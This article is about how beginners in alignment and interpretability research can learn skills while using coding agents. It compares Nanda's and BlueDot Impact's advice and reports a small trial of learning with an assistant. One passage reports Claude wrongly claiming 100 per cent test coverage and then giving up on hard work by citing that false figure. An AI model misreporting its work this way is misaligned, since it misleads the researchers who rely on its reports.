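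Perez's 70 points for getting ideas to work quickly were split into 45 for implementation speed and 25 for the ability to get things to work. For speed, *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* describes collaborators who ran so many experiments that a weekly meeting of 30 or even 60 minutes was too short to discuss them all. Perez also wanted them to design the smallest experiment that would test an idea, know when better code would save time, and ask for help as soon as they noticed they were going slowly. Getting things to work meant diagnosing failures and choosing good next steps between meetings.

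Perez thought that most people could do well on these criteria after 6 to 18 months and that practice mattered more than talent. He gave execution even more weight for people on their first project, because he usually chose the direction for them.

Agents now do some of these jobs but play almost no part in others. The right-hand column below is an estimate based on how agents performed in the experiments described earlier.

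| What Perez looked for in 2024 | What the researcher still has to do with an agent |
|---|---|
| Implement a well-scoped idea by the next day | Describe the idea precisely |
| Run more experiments than a meeting can cover | Pick the few results worth discussing |
| Design the smallest useful experiment | Much the same |
| Trade code quality against speed | Decide which code someone must read |
| Find out why something fails | Much the same, but in code she may not have written |

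In 2024, running many experiments took skill, so the number of experiments was a good sign of it. A beginner with a coding agent can now bring 30 plots to a meeting without understanding any of them. A mentor can therefore learn more than before from the 25 points for getting things to work and the 20 for driving the direction. But people used to pick up those abilities partly by writing and fixing their own code, so a beginner who skips that work needs another way to learn them.

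### Two rules for beginners

Nanda gives learners at most a month for the basics and wants them to write the code for that stage themselves. They build a simple transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2, from scratch. They also learn four techniques well enough to code them on GPT-2 Small: training a probe, using a sparse autoencoder, finding the texts that most strongly activate part of a model, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which change the answer.

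For much of this, he sends them to ARENA, a set of coding tutorials widely used to learn alignment and interpretability engineering. While working through it, they may use a model only as a tutor in a browser chat, and they may not paste in any code it writes. He rules out editors such as Cursor at this stage because the aim is to learn, not to finish the exercises.

He tells them to use assistants heavily after that month. They spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and take at least an hour after each one to work out what went wrong. He orders the skills by how quickly a person gets feedback on them. Feedback comes within minutes or hours for writing and debugging an experiment, after weeks for choosing which experiment to run next, and after months for coming up with good research ideas. He recommends starting with the fast skills and "cheating" on the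 slow ones, for example by extending a published paper instead of inventing a project.

BlueDot Impact tells people on a 30-hour research sprint to have agents write all the code, for three reasons. Thirty hours is too short to learn both engineering and research. Time saved on coding can go into extra experiments and a better write-up, which brings feedback and the next opportunity. Working with a coding agent is also a skill in itself, and BlueDot Impact expects that no amount of practice will make a person faster than the models. The post also tries to relieve the guilt of newcomers who feel that using an agent is cheating.

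Both sides tell newcomers to decide which skill they are training and choose tools that suit it. BlueDot Impact agrees that there is a time for writing every line yourself, and Nanda advises ending that period after a month. A newcomer who did ARENA by hand and then joined a sprint could follow both sets of advice, but one who goes straight into the sprint has to choose between them.

BlueDot Impact and Nanda also disagree about whether a beginner should work on research taste, the judgement of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. BlueDot Impact wants the sprint to build it. Nanda tells beginners mostly to ignore it for now, and warns that people often become confident in their ideas well before they can recognise bad ones. They disagree partly because BlueDot Impact's definition of taste includes learning from a surprising result. A beginner can practise that several times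 in a sprint, but is unlikely to learn in 30 hours which research directions are promising.

### Can someone judge code she could not have written?

Beginners may also not know what to ask when they check the code BlueDot Impact's way, by questioning the model until they feel confident. In the happiness vector experiment, a researcher who has never handled activations has no reason to ask whether the code left out the first token. She probably would ask if she had once written the loop that handles activations herself, even badly.

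On the other hand, a newcomer can run many of the best checks without programming. She has to understand the experiment to compare the vector with a random one, or to see whether multiplying it by 0 leaves the text unchanged, but an agent can write all the code. The disagreement is therefore about how much code she has to write before she understands the experiment well enough to think of such checks. Nanda's answer is about a month's worth, and BlueDot Impact's is none, at least for a sprint.

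Bau's experience helped him catch a false result in his fractal project, even though he had stopped reading the code in detail as it grew from 780 lines to more than 13,600. The project is therefore weaker support for the second view than it may seem. His two rules were to have the agent write automated tests, and then to test the tests. The tests let Claude Code work alone for about 30 minutes instead of five. He also asked for a tool to measure how much of the code the tests covered. Its first version reported 100 per cent, which Bau knew was wrong but someone without his experience might have accepted. When the work became difficult, Claude kept giving up on the grounds that coverage was already complete.

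Bau also went through the code once himself to remove confusing parts that were misleading the agent. But he had tested the page only on a Mac, and one visitor using a PC saw only a black screen.

A LessWrong writer had an agent do interpretability research for about 36 hours but was present for only a couple of them. The agent produced a huge amount of output, and when writing it up, the writer couldn't be confident in any of it.

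### A trial of learning with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how much people learn when an assistant helps them. Both worked with Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and so had little to gain from the result.

The study included 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at the same time. A randomly chosen half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked. After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints every second while other functions run and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones.

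Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible. Both groups then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested the library's concepts, reading code, and finding bugs, but not writing code, because syntax errors are easy to fix with an AI query or a web search.

The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. (In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI group did worse at every level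 of experience.

In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, and screen recordings showed some people without AI stuck on ordinary Python, such as formatting text. Once Shen and Tamkin gave everyone syntax hints, most of the speed advantage disappeared, but the AI group still learned less. So newcomers can probably ask AI for syntax as often as they like without missing what they came to learn.

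Shen and Tamkin then watched the recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
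| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, as good as the group without AI, while the twelve in the bottom three rows averaged about 33 per cent.

The seven who asked only about concepts roughly followed Nanda's rule for ARENA. The two with the highest scores did something close to what BlueDot Impact recommends. They differed from the people who handed over everything and scored 39 per cent only in asking follow-up questions. The worst results came from repeatedly asking the assistant to find and fix errors, which was also the slowest way to work. Nanda allows learners to turn to a model when they are stuck, and these results suggest asking it what an error means and then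 fixing the error oneself.

This is weak evidence for any particular habit. The groups are tiny, and because people chose how to work, those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered later. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with coding agents, because people think about the task while writing questions, and agents require fewer questions.

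BlueDot Impact could fairly reply that its readers want to learn research, and that knowing a library matters little to them. The trial did not test whether people who save time on code become better at choosing experiments. But debugging suffered most, which is a bigger problem for BlueDot Impact's advice because researchers need that skill to find out whether a surprising result is real.

### Does other research agree?

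Shen and Tamkin cite an earlier experiment by Wiles and colleagues, in which consultants without a technical background did data science with AI. The consultants did better while they had the AI and returned to their old level without it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a common pattern in controlled experiments, where AI raises performance on the task while later unaided ability stays flat or falls. How far it falls depends a lot on how the interaction is designed. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding skills at scale. Companies can see how many people use their tools but not whether those people are learning, and the experiments that do measure learning are small.

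A larger study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a practice and contest site that does not enforce any restriction on AI. Users can submit equally good solutions there whether they practise with AI or use it in place of practice. Yao checked which users later reached two international contests that supervise entrants in person and ban AI. The results are consistent with the idea that qualifying rounds admit people who practise with AI and exclude those who use it in place of practice. The study did not assign users to either group, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

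Developers are more positive. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI lets them do that they could not do before. About 37 per cent described work that had previously been beyond their reach, and developers also reported learning new skills with AI. But AI can supply a skill before it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to check that work. The survey shows only what developers believe they learned, because Choudhuri did not test them.

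People may be better at noticing that they have not learned than at noticing that they have slowed down. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the group without AI correctly reported learning more. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) describes an unfinished experiment in which programming students using ChatGPT felt more confident and found their tasks simpler, but were less confident that they could use the same skills later without help. After each week of work with an agent, a newcomer could ask herself whether she could use the same skills without it.

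### The model as a teacher

Nanda's ban on pasted code still leaves the model with plenty to do. Besides summarising papers back to it, he told Wiblin, learners should ask for exercises and comprehension questions, with feedback on what they missed. His guide describes several ways to learn from a model:

- **Exercises.** The learner puts a difficult paper in the context window and asks for problems that test her intuition. She can also ask for coding exercises in ARENA's format, with blank functions to fill in and tests that show whether they work.
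- **Quizzes.** A model can question her on the parts of probability or calculus that matter for transformers, or teach by asking questions instead of explaining.
- **Explaining back.** She describes a technique such as activation patching in her own words, with a review of the field's methods in the context window, and asks for corrections. She revises and repeats until the model has nothing left to correct.

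Nanda recommends using an anti-sycophancy prompt when explaining material back to a model. This is riskier for a beginner than for him, because she may believe a fault the model invented and replace a correct explanation with a wrong one. She should therefore ask for the passage in the review that contradicts her. Coding exercises are safer in this respect because she can run her answer, but the model may write a faulty test, so a test that keeps failing is worth reading.

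Suppose a newcomer wants to learn how steering works. She could ask a model for a template of the happiness vector code, with the functions that average the activations and add the vector left blank, along with tests on made-up activations. She fills in the blanks herself and asks the model only what things mean. This takes perhaps an afternoon, and at the end she has a working experiment she understands.

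AI companies have also built teaching into their products. Anthropic lists Claude Code's learning and explanatory modes and ChatGPT's Study Mode as examples. Nanda thinks learners can probably write a prompt that works better than the official study mode, and a specific prompt should at least suit interpretability better than a general one.

### Rules for courses and programmes

ARENA's tutorials are public, so anyone working through them alone has to enforce Nanda's rule on themselves. Bans on AI are hard to enforce even among paid participants. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were not supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to confirm that people complied. Someone who has chosen to learn interpretability has more reason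 to follow the rule than a paid participant, but a programme that bans AI from an unsupervised application task will mostly penalise honest applicants.

Brown University's *Syllabus and Policies* describes a course in which first- and second-year students build applications with coding agents, submit the transcripts of their AI sessions along with the finished programs, and learn to review code. Mentoring programmes in alignment could also ask applicants for transcripts. A transcript shows whether someone asked why the code worked or accepted whatever came back, which is hard to tell from a finished project.

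Brown University's *For Visitors* reports that students in the course built websites with agents without necessarily understanding how websites worked. Differences in students' earlier experience showed up more than the instructors had expected, both in discussions and in submitted work. One student said that an agent's code can become so messy that it is hard to extend, and two concluded that engineers still need to understand the whole project to guide the agent (Brown University, 2026).

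Newcomers may also find it harder to get a mentor's time. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) examines this problem in Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with mentors on open-source software, and argues that generative AI disrupts this route into the field and makes mentors matter more. Alignment research could face the same problem. Junior researchers used to contribute mainly implementation, while mentors supplied the direction. Papailiopoulos used to ask students to run quick feasibility checks, but now gives those checks to Claude Code. Students lose a small, well-defined task that taught them something, so mentors may have to assign such tasks on purpose, even when an agent would be faster.

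### What the job still requires

In a meeting that the Bau Lab recorded in April 2026, a visitor asked whether the lab had a general philosophy about what counts as a model's thinking. Someone, apparently Bau, replied that the lab's charter is to help people deal with "the complexity of very complex systems", though the transcript gives his name to everyone in the room. The reply was about interpretability research, not coding, but Bau raises a similar concern about programs in his essay on vibe coding. He warns that people who add complexity faster than they can understand it may lose the ability to make good decisions.

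One project in the same meeting began because a lab member distrusted the good score of a probe that predicts a user's gender. The member suspected that probes often detect particular words rather than the concept that researchers credit them with, and listed the words most typical of each gender in the training data. Claude then took minutes to write test sentences by speakers who were clearly women but used words typical of the men, such as words about video games. The probe did worse than chance on these sentences.

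Chris Wendler, a postdoctoral researcher in the lab, had a model that had learned a very simple task, but a bug in the evaluation code made the model seem unable to learn it. Someone who can't debug might have dropped the idea.

Both researchers needed to know what the numbers should look like to notice that something was wrong. In a February session that the Bau Lab (2026) recorded, Bau told listeners to look at their data and make a habit of drawing simple scatter plots before trying more complex methods. An agent can draw the plots, so a beginner can follow this advice from her first day, even on a sprint.

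A newcomer with only 30 hours can still write part of the code by hand. In the happiness vector experiment, perhaps 20 lines do the actual interpretability. They collect the activations, average them, subtract, and add the result back while the model writes. She could write those lines and fix her own mistakes in them in two or three hours, with a model to answer questions. An agent can write the rest, such as the requests for prompts, the code that stores the ratings, and the plots. She would still have about 27 hours for research, and she would know which questions to ask about the code she didn't write.
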